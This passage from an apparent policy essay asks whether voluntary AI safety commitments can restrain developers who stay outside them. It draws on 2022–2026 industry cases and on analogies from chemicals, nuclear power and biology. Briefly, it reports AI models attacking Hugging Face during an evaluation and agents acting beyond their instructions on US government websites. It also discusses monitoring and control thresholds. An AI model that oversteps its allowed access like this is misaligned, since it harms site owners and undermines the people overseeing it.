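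Anthropic expects that it will often lack the information to tell which of its three situations applies and will have to use its judgement. A company that keeps its safeguards secret could therefore weaken a rival's obligation to delay, even if those safeguards are good.

### Stable Diffusion, 2022

The clearest early case of an outsider releasing what others had held back involved image generators in 2022, a year before the White House commitments. In April, OpenAI announced DALL·E 2, which makes pictures from written descriptions. The company admitted users gradually from a waiting list, filtered their requests and barred them from uploading realistic faces for editing. Google announced a comparable model, Imagen, in May but withheld it from the public, citing possible misuse and social biases in the training data. On 22 August the start-up Stability AI published the weights of Stable Diffusion,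 built with academic researchers and Runway. The licence prohibited specified harmful uses, but anyone who downloaded the model could disable its safety filter.

OpenAI soon loosened its restrictions. It allowed users to edit uploaded faces on 19 September, dropped the waiting list on 28 September and opened the model to outside software developers in November. Google loosened its own restrictions far less. Its first public step, also in November, was a narrow demonstration in a test app, where people could design imaginary cities and monsters.

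The timing suggests that Stable Diffusion put pressure on OpenAI, but it doesn't show that the release caused the changes. OpenAI had already announced in July that it would invite a million people from the waiting list, and Midjourney, another competitor, opened its own image generator to the public that same month. OpenAI attributed the changes to better filters and lessons from early users. At most, the evidence seems to show that competition brought forward a wider release OpenAI was already planning. Neither company responded by publishing its own weights, so the least careful developer did not set the standard for everyone. Because neither had yet adopted a safety framework, the case can only test whether an outsider creates pressure, not whether a clause about rivals turns that pressure into weaker rules.

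The case shows how little a developer's later caution achieves once weights are public. In October 2022 Runway published version 1.5 of Stable Diffusion while Stability was still holding it back. Stability asked for its removal, then withdrew the request. Stability filtered sexual images out of the training data for version 2, but people could keep using the earlier versions. It signed the White House commitments in September 2023, but this had no effect on the copies of those versions already in circulation.

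### How well signatories have kept their word

If signatories do not keep their promises, a refuser gives up little by staying out, and its rivals are at less of a disadvantage than they say. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, examined all 16 companies that signed the 2023 commitments. They split the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had arranged outside red-teaming. A company scored 1 on an indicator if its public documents up to 31 December 2024 showed it had done what it promised, and 0 otherwise.

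The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. Scores were weakest on the security of model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 companies, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero. Companies that signed earlier tended to do better. The six highest scorers, each with at least 60%, had all signed in the first round, in July 2023, and belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety work.

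These differences are hard to interpret. The first signatories were mostly large frontier developers with established safety teams. Some of the September group hardly develop models at all, and Apple had been a signatory for only five months when the researchers stopped collecting evidence. The method also treats a lack of public disclosure as failure, although only one of the eight commitments required public reporting. A company may have good reasons not to describe how it guards its weights, so the 17% probably understates what companies do. The scores may also make the pledge look more effective than it was. Wang and colleagues did not score any company that had refused to sign, so a high score cannot show that signing changed anything.

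Later cases concern promises that the companies wrote themselves. Gallagher drew on a tracker of safety policies run by the Midas Project, a watchdog group, and described several from 2025 and 2026:

- In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated "High" for cybersecurity. By Gallagher's reading, that rating called for safeguards against misalignment that OpenAI had not fully put in place. OpenAI argued that the wording was ambiguous and that the requirement applied only to models that could also act on their own for long periods.
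- That month Google released an updated "Deep Think" mode for Gemini 3, which scored 84.6% on a reasoning test where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google's framework requires new evaluations after a material increase in performance. A spokesperson first pointed to the evaluations of the older model, then added that Google had carried out further ones.
- xAI had set a rule in August 2025 against deploying a model that lied more than half the time on a standard test. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9%, on the ground that the rule did not cover coding models.

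OpenAI disputes that it broke its framework, and an outsider can't settle the question because no independent body rules on such disagreements before a release. In their defense, the three companies relied on ambiguity, an earlier evaluation and a narrow reading of scope. None pointed to a careless rival, so deleting the clauses on rivals would not have prevented any of these releases.

Anthropic is the exception, since it cited competition as its reason for rewriting its policy. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, argued that it could not make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". But its closest competitors, OpenAI and Google, had also signed the Seoul commitments. Gallagher also cites a 2024 prediction by Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient, because investors and suppliers of computing power would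 not tolerate the lost returns. If they are right, signatories would weaken one another's promises even if every developer had joined. A developer that refuses to join adds to the pressure to abandon those promises and gives signatories a respectable reason for doing so.

### Holding back alone

Developers have still held back without waiting for rivals. In April 2026 Anthropic judged the hacking ability of its model Claude Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release, so it gave the model only to selected organisations to help them secure their software. It gave up wider sales until June, when it launched a model of the same class with added safeguards.

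OpenAI paused training at least twice. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, gave two reasons: OpenAI's models had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during an evaluation, and preliminary evidence indicated that a coming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" threshold for cyber capabilities in the company's safety framework. Heath (2026) added in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company was moving resources towards safety.

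The pause covered reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts. Liu (2026) reported in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, that OpenAI suspended this work for two weeks on its newest models intended for release. Some of the work had resumed by mid-August, but the largest planned run remained on hold. OpenAI also estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing as the model activity it monitored.

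The second pause came in late September, after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had acted beyond their instructions on US government websites. The company promised to resume training only once it was confident it had additional safeguards, and it expected to pause again (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). President Trump had ruled out "putting on brakes", so OpenAI did not pause simply because it expected an order from Washington.

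These pauses count against the claim that no developer can risk stopping alone. OpenAI did not have a comfortable lead. Liu reported that its revenue for the second quarter of 2026 was $6.7 billion, while Anthropic had disclosed more than $11.5 billion, and that some OpenAI investors were disappointed. But OpenAI may have sacrificed little. Sam Altman, its chief executive, still expected to release new models soon, and Astra was on the market by 11 September. Some of the online commenters Liu quoted wondered how outsiders could check that the safety work was complete, or whether a pause might become a convenient explanation for a disappointing training run.

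Anthropic announced a longer delay on 30 November. It postponed the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Landymore (2026) reported in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that the company would also wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve later ones. Anthropic called the delay a precaution, not a response to a particular incident.

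So far, leading developers have shown that they will wait for weeks or a few months. That is much shorter than the open-ended pause in Anthropic's first policy, which might have lasted until somebody solved a hard research problem. OpenAI's two pauses also followed embarrassing failures of its own, when carrying on would have hurt its reputation more than usual.

### OpenAI's proposal for shared limits

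OpenAI has concluded that restraint should be collective. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that Altman discussed at a staff meeting in September a voluntary pause coordinated with rival laboratories. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, on 30 November, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people, but still considered it "imperative to continue building smarter AI".

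Under the plan's two principles, the limits can loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and a developer must show sufficient safeguards before it passes each threshold. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reported that OpenAI wants the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. The company argued that cautious laboratories need shared rules to avoid falling behind, and that its own September pause had come "at a real competitive cost". A common threshold would answer the objection to conditional clauses, since all developers would have to meet the same test before moving on and would no longer adjust their safeguards to the weakest rival's.

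To compare models, OpenAI suggests perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ to the n pieces of text that actually come next, its perplexity is

(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

A model that assigns probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 to three successive pieces of text has a perplexity of 4, the same as if each piece were one of four equally likely options. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so a limit on capability would set a minimum perplexity. Developers' figures would be comparable only if they used the same text and counted its pieces in the same way.

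Perplexity may miss much of what makes a model capable. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at tasks without making it better at predicting text, so a limit on perplexity alone could push developers towards that kind of training.

The proposal doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a laboratory that ignored the rules. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, dismissed it as a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is too harsh on the principle but fair about the present text, because a threshold without a number doesn't yet forbid anything. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* noted how hard it is to get every frontier developer to agree, and competition law may restrict what rivals can arrange among themselves.

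Altman and Brockman called their refusal to surrender human control "a commitment every frontier lab should be willing to make". If one lab with a competitive model were unwilling, the others would have to either keep to the limit while it pulled ahead or fall back on their own frameworks, under which its refusal could already be a reason to relax their commitments.

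## Industry peer pressure and reputation

When a developer rejects a shared limit, its rivals can try to make the refusal embarrassing or bad for business. They have no authority over the developer, so they must work through people it needs, such as researchers and customers. The strength of the pressure depends on what those people can see and what else they want.

### How pressure could reach an outsider

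Researchers may be the most promising source of peer pressure. Few people can build frontier models, and some of them care how their employer handles the risks. They can turn down an offer, or resign and say why, as Jacob Coxon did when he left Anthropic in early September 2026 and warned about increasingly powerful AI. But a developer that refuses to join voluntary commitments can offer researchers more money. Karpf (2026) noted in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic's competitors were offering top engineers eight- or nine-figure pay.

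Customers care most about harms to themselves. A bank that fears an AI agent will leak its data has good reason to prefer a well-tested model, but much less reason to pay extra for safeguards that stop that model from helping a stranger build a weapon.

Investors can push a developer toward caution or away from it, because a disaster could wipe out their stake but caution may reduce their returns. At Meta they have little say, because Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes.

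The press can single out a holdout if somebody publishes a list of participants. In June 2026, the Trump administration was urging Meta to submit its models for federal review. *The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) described Meta as the last holdout among major US developers. *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (Hale, 2026) reported that the scheme was voluntary and that OpenAI and Google already took part.

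Rivals have their own motive to restrain a refuser, since the public may blame the whole industry for one company's accident. Barnett and King (2008), in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that accidents at one American chemical firm also hurt the share prices of others. Rivals also have the expertise to review a new model. Elon Musk suggested in the summer of 2026 that competitors should have a week or two to review each new model, because they could spot problems and would want to keep one another honest (Huamani, 2026, *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*). But rivals would also profit if a competitor's launch were delayed, so a refuser could reasonably distrust their verdict.

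### The race to the top

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has long argued that a careful company can lead others to act more responsibly, and he restated the case in November 2026. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a "Race to the Top" as showing that responsible practices are possible and using "market-like forces" to spread them. It argues that other companies can adopt safety techniques once Anthropic publishes them, that good practices attract talented people and so give competitors a reason to copy those practices, and that detailed public analysis of risks improves outside oversight.

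Amodei's main evidence comes from recruitment. Many of Anthropic's recruits joined because of some responsible practice, and he asks each of them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that those companies almost always become "much more interested" in the practice after hearing this from a few candidates. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. He admits that the strategy involves a tension, because a leading company has more influence over the others but also speeds up the field by staying ahead.

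The recruitment story is plausible, but it is one participant's recollection, and it describes interest rather than adoption. Better evidence would be a practice with a known starting date that rivals copied despite some disadvantage to themselves, without a government request or an accident to explain why. If the pressure comes through recruits, the companies that lose the most candidates to Anthropic should also be the first to copy it. To show that the pressure also affects companies that refuse to join, at least one company that had objected would have to change.

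The best-known possible example of peer pressure among AI developers is the spread of safety frameworks after Anthropic published the first. But governments also pressed for them. The British government asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before its November 2023 summit, and the Seoul commitments later required signatories to have a framework. This gave companies a reason to write frameworks, though Anthropic's example may have shaped the content.

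A more recent test of peer pressure began in September 2026, when Amodei proposed that outside experts work inside each frontier company with access like an employee's. Anthropic committed to this unilaterally. OpenAI has made the same commitment, and Satya Nadella of Microsoft said his company liked the idea, according to Huamani. This is what the peer pressure theory predicts, but OpenAI may have had other reasons to commit, since it already favoured slower development and was dealing with incidents involving its own agents.

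Karpf doubts that such evaluators would stay independent. Amodei had compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but the government requires banks to have those supervisors. Evaluators paid a fraction of what the engineers beside them earn might soon apply for jobs at the company, and evaluators on equal pay would probably depend on industry money. Karpf compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before its collapse. If Karpf is right, companies may be copying a practice that looks better than it is.

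A leader's example can also weaken restraint. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise of an open-ended pause, which made it easier for others to say that no serious developer could risk one. Amodei does not rely on example alone, since the same essay proposes legislation.

### Meta refuses a slowdown and signs the Accord

On 12 September 2026 Amodei published an essay calling for slower development. Within nine hours Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had endorsed it (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Meta was now the most conspicuous American developer outside the group, and the other leaders had just shown that they would make some sacrifice, which made this an unusually strong test of peer pressure.

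Zuckerberg rejected the idea within days. He wrote that each laboratory was responsible for going no faster than was safe and had good reason to do so, and that companies already faced "significant liability" for harm. He said Meta had delayed its Muse agent for several months to make it safe and secure, and added, "We didn't call for everyone else to do this before we would." He also wanted companies to use most of their computing power to serve people instead of racing towards AI that improves itself (ABC News, *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach*, 2026).

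A company can pause for its own reasons without a rival's permission, as OpenAI has done. Critics of coordination also include people with no product to protect, such as David Sacks, a former Trump official. He dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down on their own, arguing that their call for coordination would otherwise look like an attempt at regulatory capture.

Jensen Huang of Nvidia went further than Zuckerberg. He thought each company should take its time until it was confident of releasing something the market would appreciate. He said new laws were unnecessary because "the market forces are already there" (Huamani). Nvidia would probably sell fewer chips in a slowdown, so his view warrants caution, though this doesn't make it wrong.

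Both men rely on incentives that work best when the harm falls on a paying customer or on someone who can sue. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay about $18 billion to settle claims by dozens of states that it had misled consumers about the harm its social media could do to young people (Reuters, *Zuckerberg pushes back against industrywide AI slowdown*, 2026). That settlement came only after the platforms had been in use for years. After a catastrophe, payment would come too late, and the damages could exceed what the company could pay.

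Zuckerberg did not soften under criticism. He told NBC News, in an interview that Reuters reported on 26 September, that he saw no need for "some kind of industrywide coordination". Three days later he signed the White House Accord, which he had drafted. He described it to reporters as "a start" and something the whole industry could agree on, according to Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*. Meta stayed out of the Paris Call in November.

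#### What changed at Meta

So far the visible change is a set of dated promises. On 3 December the six companies that had signed the Accord met the administration's AI task force and agreed to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timeline for technical controls by 31 December. They also agreed to have minimum standards for those controls in place by 31 January 2027, and will "aim" to have an independent board committee review compliance by the same date (The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). The pledges are still voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

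None of those deadlines had passed by 6 December, so it was too early to say whether Meta would keep its word. An outside auditor with real access would add meaningfully to what the company already does. But there is no sign that the Accord slowed Meta down. Thirteen days after signing, the company introduced what it called its most capable models to date (Meta, *Introducing Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full*, 2026). It described safeguards for agents that act on a user's behalf (Pogorelec, 2026, *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf*), but it had already published an account of its testing in April, months before anyone asked it to sign (Meta, *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI*). The Accord can't have caused the Muse delay either, because the delay came first.

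#### Why Meta signed

The Accord's terms explain a good deal. Zuckerberg objected to companies coordinating their pace of development, and the Accord doesn't mention pace, so he could sign it without changing his mind. The idea also came to him in the same week as the NBC report, which makes a sudden change of mind unlikely. But undemanding terms can't be the whole explanation, because the Paris Call doesn't limit the pace of development either.

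For Meta, the main difference between the two texts may be US government support. The American president backed the Accord, while his government stayed out of the Paris Call. Google and xAI made the same choice as Meta, although Hassabis and Musk had backed a slowdown. A company's opinion of coordinated pacing therefore doesn't predict which text it signed, whereas US government support is consistent with all three companies' choices.

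Meta also faced possible federal regulation. In August the White House was considering a body that would have tested models before release. It was modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which the American securities industry funds and the government supervises. Zuckerberg had warned in an article that month that a policy delaying releases by even one month would seriously endanger America's lead over China (Zhang, *Meta扎克伯格曾私下致电特朗普：别设AI监管机构*, on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn). He also raised concerns about the regulator when Trump called him. He did not ask Trump to drop the plan, but argued that any appointees should share the president's light-touch approach (The News International, *Zuckerberg secretly pushed back on Trump's AI regulator plan*, 2026).

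The rival proposal was a voluntary ratings scheme like the film industry's. Constantin (2026, *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run*) saw a pattern in which binding reviews became voluntary after contact with industry. The Accord fits that pattern, and it resembles the bargain in Dawson and Segerson's model, where firms accept a voluntary agreement to avoid something worse. The threat from the White House was weak by then, since Trump promised on the day of the signing that he would "never stifle" the technology (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Read the deal*). Congress was less predictable. Legislators were begging Speaker Mike Johnson to keep the House in session and act on AI, according to Berkowitz, and Zuckerberg arrived at the idea in conversation with Johnson.

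Peer pressure is the weakest of the three explanations, because Zuckerberg seems to have influenced the other companies at least as much as they influenced him. He repeated his refusal after their leaders had stated their positions, then persuaded the companies to sign a text with no slowdown in it. Peer pressure may still have affected the timing by making it awkward for Meta to offer nothing.

### Moonshot's smaller step

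Moonshot, a developer based in Beijing, took a more concrete step without signing any of the four texts. It removed cyberattack material from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, released on 23 October 2026, to limit misuse. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, compared with 33% for the previous model.

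Removing the data made sense because Moonshot was about to publish the model's weights. Users can remove refusals more easily than they can restore knowledge the model never acquired, which takes data and computing power for further training. The removal lowered the model's score by 9.5 points, but it still scored 48 points above its predecessor. The public got a much more capable hacking tool than before, though a weaker one than Moonshot could have released.

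The case shows that an outsider may restrain itself, but it doesn't show why Moonshot did. Moonshot may have worried about its reputation abroad, regulators in either country, or the harm itself. Some Chinese companies have also made safety commitments through a domestic industry alliance, so a firm missing from the four international and American lists may still have made commitments elsewhere. Peer pressure, if it played a part, didn't change the decision to publish the weights, which matters more than the 9.5 points.

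### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

Other industries have tried peer pressure long enough for researchers to measure the results. In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the chemical industry's reputation worldwide. The American industry's trade association responded in the late 1980s with Responsible Care, a set of principles and management codes that every member had to adopt. For years the association relied on meetings, shared advice and embarrassment in front of peers, with no outside audits and no expulsions of members that fell short.

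King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether peer pressure and reputation were enough to make the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme work. They used US federal data on toxic releases from 1987 to 1996, weighted each chemical by its toxicity, and compared each plant's emissions with those expected for its size and sector. Members tended to be dirtier than non-members and improved more slowly after the programme began. Anyone who took membership as a sign of good performance, or its absence as a sign of carelessness, would have been misled.

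*Industry Self-Regulation and Adverse Selection* (Lenox and Nash, 2003) compared four trade-association programmes and found that heavier polluters were more likely to join Responsible Care, the chemical industry's programme, possibly because they had the most to gain from a respectable label. The forest industry's association did expel members, and its programme did not attract polluters in this way. A credible threat of expulsion thus changes who joins as well as how members behave.

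The same selection makes the programme's effect difficult to measure, because dirty firms might have improved slowly anyway. To address this, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, predicted whether each plant's firm would participate from the characteristics of the firm's other plants. They compared plants that differed in predicted participation but were otherwise alike. Between 1988 and 2001, participation raised a plant's toxicity-weighted air pollution by 15.9% relative to similar plants outside the programme. Pollution across all the plants in the sample was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase was equivalent to nearly four years of that decline. The estimate depends on the assumption that the other plants' characteristics affect a plant's pollution only through participation, which is debatable when one head office runs them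 all.

Finger and Gamper-Rabindran found the reverse for accidents in a companion paper, *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013). Participation reduced them by about three per 100 plants a year, or 69%. The two results can both be true. Peers had a reason to care about explosions, which make the news, cost the owner money and embarrass the whole industry, but could mostly ignore gradual releases of toxic chemicals, which may go unnoticed outside the neighbourhood.

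This suggests that peer pressure among AI developers would work better against failures that embarrass the whole industry, such as an agent breaking into a government website, than against risks that build up out of sight, such as carelessness in training a model kept for internal use. Even the encouraging result covers only members of the programme, so it is not evidence about pressure on firms that stayed outside.

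In the mid-2000s the association began to require outside certification of members' management systems. All the pollution and accident estimates above use data from before that change, so they reflect peer pressure without an auditor. The Accord includes an auditor, which makes it more like the later version of Responsible Care. But a certificate can show that a company has a management system without showing that its emissions are low, and an audit of AI controls could have the same limitation. The Accord also has no equivalent of expulsion.

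### Nuclear operators and the limits of criticism

The most successful case of peer pressure in a dangerous industry is probably American nuclear power. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in March 1979, the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and every company that operated a reactor joined. The companies had an incentive to press one another on safety because another serious accident anywhere could have turned the public against every plant in the country. The title of the standard account, *Hostages of Each Other* (Rees 1994), refers to this shared risk.

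INPO sends teams, which include experienced staff from other utilities, to inspect each plant. The teams grade the plant's performance and report in confidence to its chief executive. When the chief executives meet, each can learn how their plants compare with the others. They understand exactly what a poor grade means, and they know that another utility's mistake could hurt them too.

Insurance and regulation added to the peer pressure on American utilities to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). American law makes reactor operators share the cost of a large accident at any one plant once the damage exceeds that plant's own insurance. The industry's mutual insurer required INPO membership and considered its assessments when setting premiums. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licensed every reactor and could close it. A utility that refused to join would have faced trouble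 with its insurance and closer attention from the regulator, so full membership is weak evidence that reputation can get a company to join when it is determined to refuse.

Even with this support, criticism sometimes failed. INPO repeatedly criticized the Philadelphia Electric Company's Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, but senior managers did not fix the problems. On 31 March 1987 the Commission ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. Peer pressure became more effective after the shutdown. INPO told the company's leaders that corporate management was at fault and rejected their first recovery plans as inadequate. The company's two most senior executives left in 1988, and the plant did not begin to restart until 1989.

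Philadelphia Electric was able to ignore its critics for years, even though it belonged to INPO, shared insurance with them and could have lost its licence. A frontier developer outside a voluntary pledge has none of those ties. It also competes with the companies that would be criticising it, whereas the utilities of the 1980s mostly served separate regions and could tell each other about their failures without losing customers. Musk's proposal that AI companies review one another's models would recreate INPO's inspections, but without a regulator, a developer that refused to take part could turn the inspectors away.

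## Professional codes and research moratoria

A developer that refuses inspections still has to employ engineers, who may have duties under a professional code as well as to the company. Such a code can restrain someone who rejects it only if they would lose something they need by breaking it. A licensing board may be able to withdraw the right to practise, which is why a doctor cannot opt out of medical ethics. An employer or a funder may require compliance. If none of these applies, colleagues may report a breach to someone with the power to act.

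### What expulsion from the ACM or IEEE would cost

Computing has two large professional bodies, the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) and the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE). In its code, the ACM (2018) asks for "extraordinary care" over the risks of machine learning systems. If nobody can reliably predict a system's future risks, its makers must keep reassessing them while people use it, or not deploy it. Members must also report signs of danger, and may need to "blow the whistle" when leaders do nothing. These duties apply to ACM members whether they work at Anthropic or at a company that has signed no safety pledge.

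The penalties are mild by comparison. Under the procedures the ACM had in 2022, complaints concern members' conduct, normally within the past 180 days, and the heaviest sanction is expulsion. After a hearing before the full governing council, three quarters of all council members must vote for a sanction. The ACM can also decline a case if another organisation has a more substantial interest in it, as might well be true of a dispute inside an AI company. Most of the process is confidential, so an expelled engineer might not attract much publicity. Communications of the ACM described a draft policy that would have disclosed more about violations than the ACM or other professional societies normally do.

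Every IEEE member agrees to its code on joining, according to IEEE's *Ethical Guidelines & Policies*, and IEEE's *Member Conduct Committee* describes how the organisation can suspend or expel those who break it. But IEEE's *Ethics Reporting Line* does not accept complaints about any other organisation, including members' employers. It advises members with ethical concerns about an employer to find their own counsel or consult the employer, even if that employer is an AI developer that refuses to join voluntary commitments.

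Expulsion from a professional body would hurt an academic more than an engineer at a frontier AI developer. SIGCHI, the ACM's group for research on how people use computers, lists penalties such as bans on attending ACM events, publishing in ACM venues and receiving awards, some of them for life. The engineer would still have a job, a salary and access to compute. Much of the important research in AI appears on companies' own websites or at conferences the ACM does not run, such as NeurIPS and ICML. The professional codes also bind individuals, so the company itself has no membership to lose.

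A licence would change this, and the United States has tried one. Texas began to license software engineers in 1998, and a national examination followed in 2013 (National Society of Professional Engineers, 2018). NCEES, the council that sets American engineering examinations, dropped it after 81 candidates took it in five sittings. Few people had a reason to take it, because employers can hire unlicensed programmers for almost any job. In Britain, an engineer expelled from the Institution of Engineering and Technology can lose professional registration under its *Rules of Conduct* (2024), but can still lawfully train a model.

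An employer could write either code into its contracts, but a developer that rejects a norm is unlikely to enforce it against itself. Frontier companies are also funded by investment and sales, so they have no research funder to satisfy. Biologists often do, and their moratoria show that this makes a considerable difference.

### The pause on recombinant DNA

In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford University and ten other scientists published a letter about recombinant DNA, which researchers make by joining genetic material from different organisms. They asked colleagues everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment: giving bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, and putting DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause cancer, into a form that bacteria could copy. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California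 and agreed to resume most of the work under containment that matched the risk, but not to do a few experiments.

The pause held before any funding rules existed, and no breach has come to light. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the field, issued its guidelines only in June 1976. But the letter had asked the NIH to consider writing them, so anyone who ignored the letter could expect trouble with a funder later.

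Other conditions were unusually favourable too. Few laboratories had mastered the technique, and Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had done most to develop it, had both signed the letter. The pause was narrow and lasted only seven months. By the time of the meeting, James Watson, another signatory, wanted to lift it. The pause might have broken down if the other signatories had tried to keep it going for years.

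From 1976 the NIH made its guidelines a condition of its grants, and compliance was good but not perfect. In 1977 researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, who were racing to clone the rat insulin gene, used a carrier molecule that the NIH had not yet certified. They destroyed the material and repeated the work with an approved carrier. The public learned of the breach months later, and the main consequence was an embarrassing Senate hearing. The funding condition didn't prevent the breach, but it did give the team a reason to start again.

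Companies are the closest parallel to an AI developer, but the 1974 pause on recombinant DNA research provides little evidence of how they respond to a voluntary pause, because hardly any were doing this work then. Genentech, the first well-known company built on the technique, was founded in 1976. The NIH had no authority over privately funded research, but drug companies said they would follow its guidelines, and some asked it for permission to grow modified bacteria in volumes above its ten-litre limit.

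They had good reasons to cooperate. Congress was considering bills in 1977 that would have made the rules binding on industry, and the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, imposed them on every laboratory within its limits. This resembles the bargain in Dawson and Segerson's model. Compliance also became easier, since the NIH relaxed the guidelines starting in 1979 as fears about the technique receded. An AI developer that agreed to restraint could not count on the same relief, because the danger may grow as models improve.

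Berg doubted that Asilomar's success would be easy to repeat. In a 2008 *Nature* essay, he argued that publicly funded scientists have to act early, before corporate scientists dominate a field and it is too late. By that standard, frontier AI is long past the point where a conference like Asilomar could work by itself.

### Martin Cline and the reach of a funder

The American blood specialist Martin Cline got around his own institution by going abroad. In July 1980 he tried to treat two patients, one in Israel and one in Italy, for beta-thalassaemia, an inherited blood disorder, by putting new genes into their bone marrow cells. His employer, the University of California, Los Angeles, had been considering his proposal for more than a year and rejected it that month, after he had gone ahead. The Israeli reviewers did not know he was using recombinant genes. The treatment had no clear effect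 on either patient.

The story reached the press in October. Cline resigned as head of his division, and in 1981 the NIH concluded that he had broken its rules on human subjects and on recombinant DNA. He lost some of his federal grants and had to accept closer supervision of the rest, but he kept his professorship.

The NIH could punish Cline for work in Jerusalem and Naples because he needed its money in Los Angeles. This gave the funding penalty an advantage over a rule that applies only within one country. But it came too late for the two patients, and it would not have affected a researcher with private backing. The penalty may have deterred others. The first approved gene therapy in the United States did not take place until 1990, but the methods of 1980 were so poor that researchers also had scientific reasons to wait.

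### He Jiankui

In December 2015 the scientific academies of the United States, Britain and China convened a summit on human gene editing in Washington. Its organisers declared that it would be irresponsible to edit embryos for a pregnancy until researchers had resolved the safety questions and there was "broad societal consensus" about the use. A child can pass on changes made to the embryo. Within three years He Jiankui, a biophysicist at the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen, edited embryos for a pregnancy anyway.

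- **2016 to early 2017:** He told a few American scientists what he had in mind. From March 2017 he recruited couples in which the man had HIV, with the aim of giving their children a gene variant that protects against the virus.
- **April 2018:** He informed at least two scientists abroad that a woman was pregnant.
- **Autumn 2018:** She gave birth to twin girls. On 8 November He entered the trial in a Chinese registry, long after it had begun.
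- **25 November 2018:** *MIT Technology Review* found the registry entry and revealed the project. He announced the births in online videos, and three days later defended the work at the second summit, in Hong Kong.
- **January 2019:** Investigators in Guangdong province reported that he had forged an ethical review. His university dismissed him.
- **30 December 2019:** A court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison and a fine of three million yuan for practising medicine illegally. Two colleagues received lighter sentences.

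Several people could have raised the alarm. Stephen Quake of Stanford, He's former supervisor, heard of the idea in 2016 and urged him to get ethical approval. Matthew Porteus, also of Stanford, heard in February 2018 that He had this approval. Porteus told him at length why the plan was wrong, and assumed that he would then consult senior colleagues in China. Craig Mello, a Nobel laureate at the University of Massachusetts, learned of the pregnancy by email. Mello objected to the risk to the child and asked not to hear more, but stayed on as an adviser to one of He's companies until the news broke. Stanford later cleared its researchers of misconduct.

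None of these men approved of what he heard, so they shared a norm, but they had no obvious place to take their concerns. Scientists are used to keeping one another's unpublished work confidential, and He's claim to have ethical approval made it easy to assume that someone in China was already overseeing the work. Chinese rules from 2003 prohibited implanting edited embryos, so a message to the health ministry might have stopped him. Each critic instead tried to persuade He, the one person already convinced that he was right. In that respect, the case is a fair example of the unilateralist's curse.

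He also had less to lose than Cline. According to the Guangdong investigators, he had raised the money himself, so no public funder could cut him off, and he was on unpaid leave from his university. The statement from the 2015 summit carried no penalty. Only criminal law eventually stopped him, and prosecutors had to use a general offence that fitted the case awkwardly. China has since made implanting an edited human embryo a specific crime, punishable by up to seven years in prison.

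### Embryo editing after the call for a moratorium

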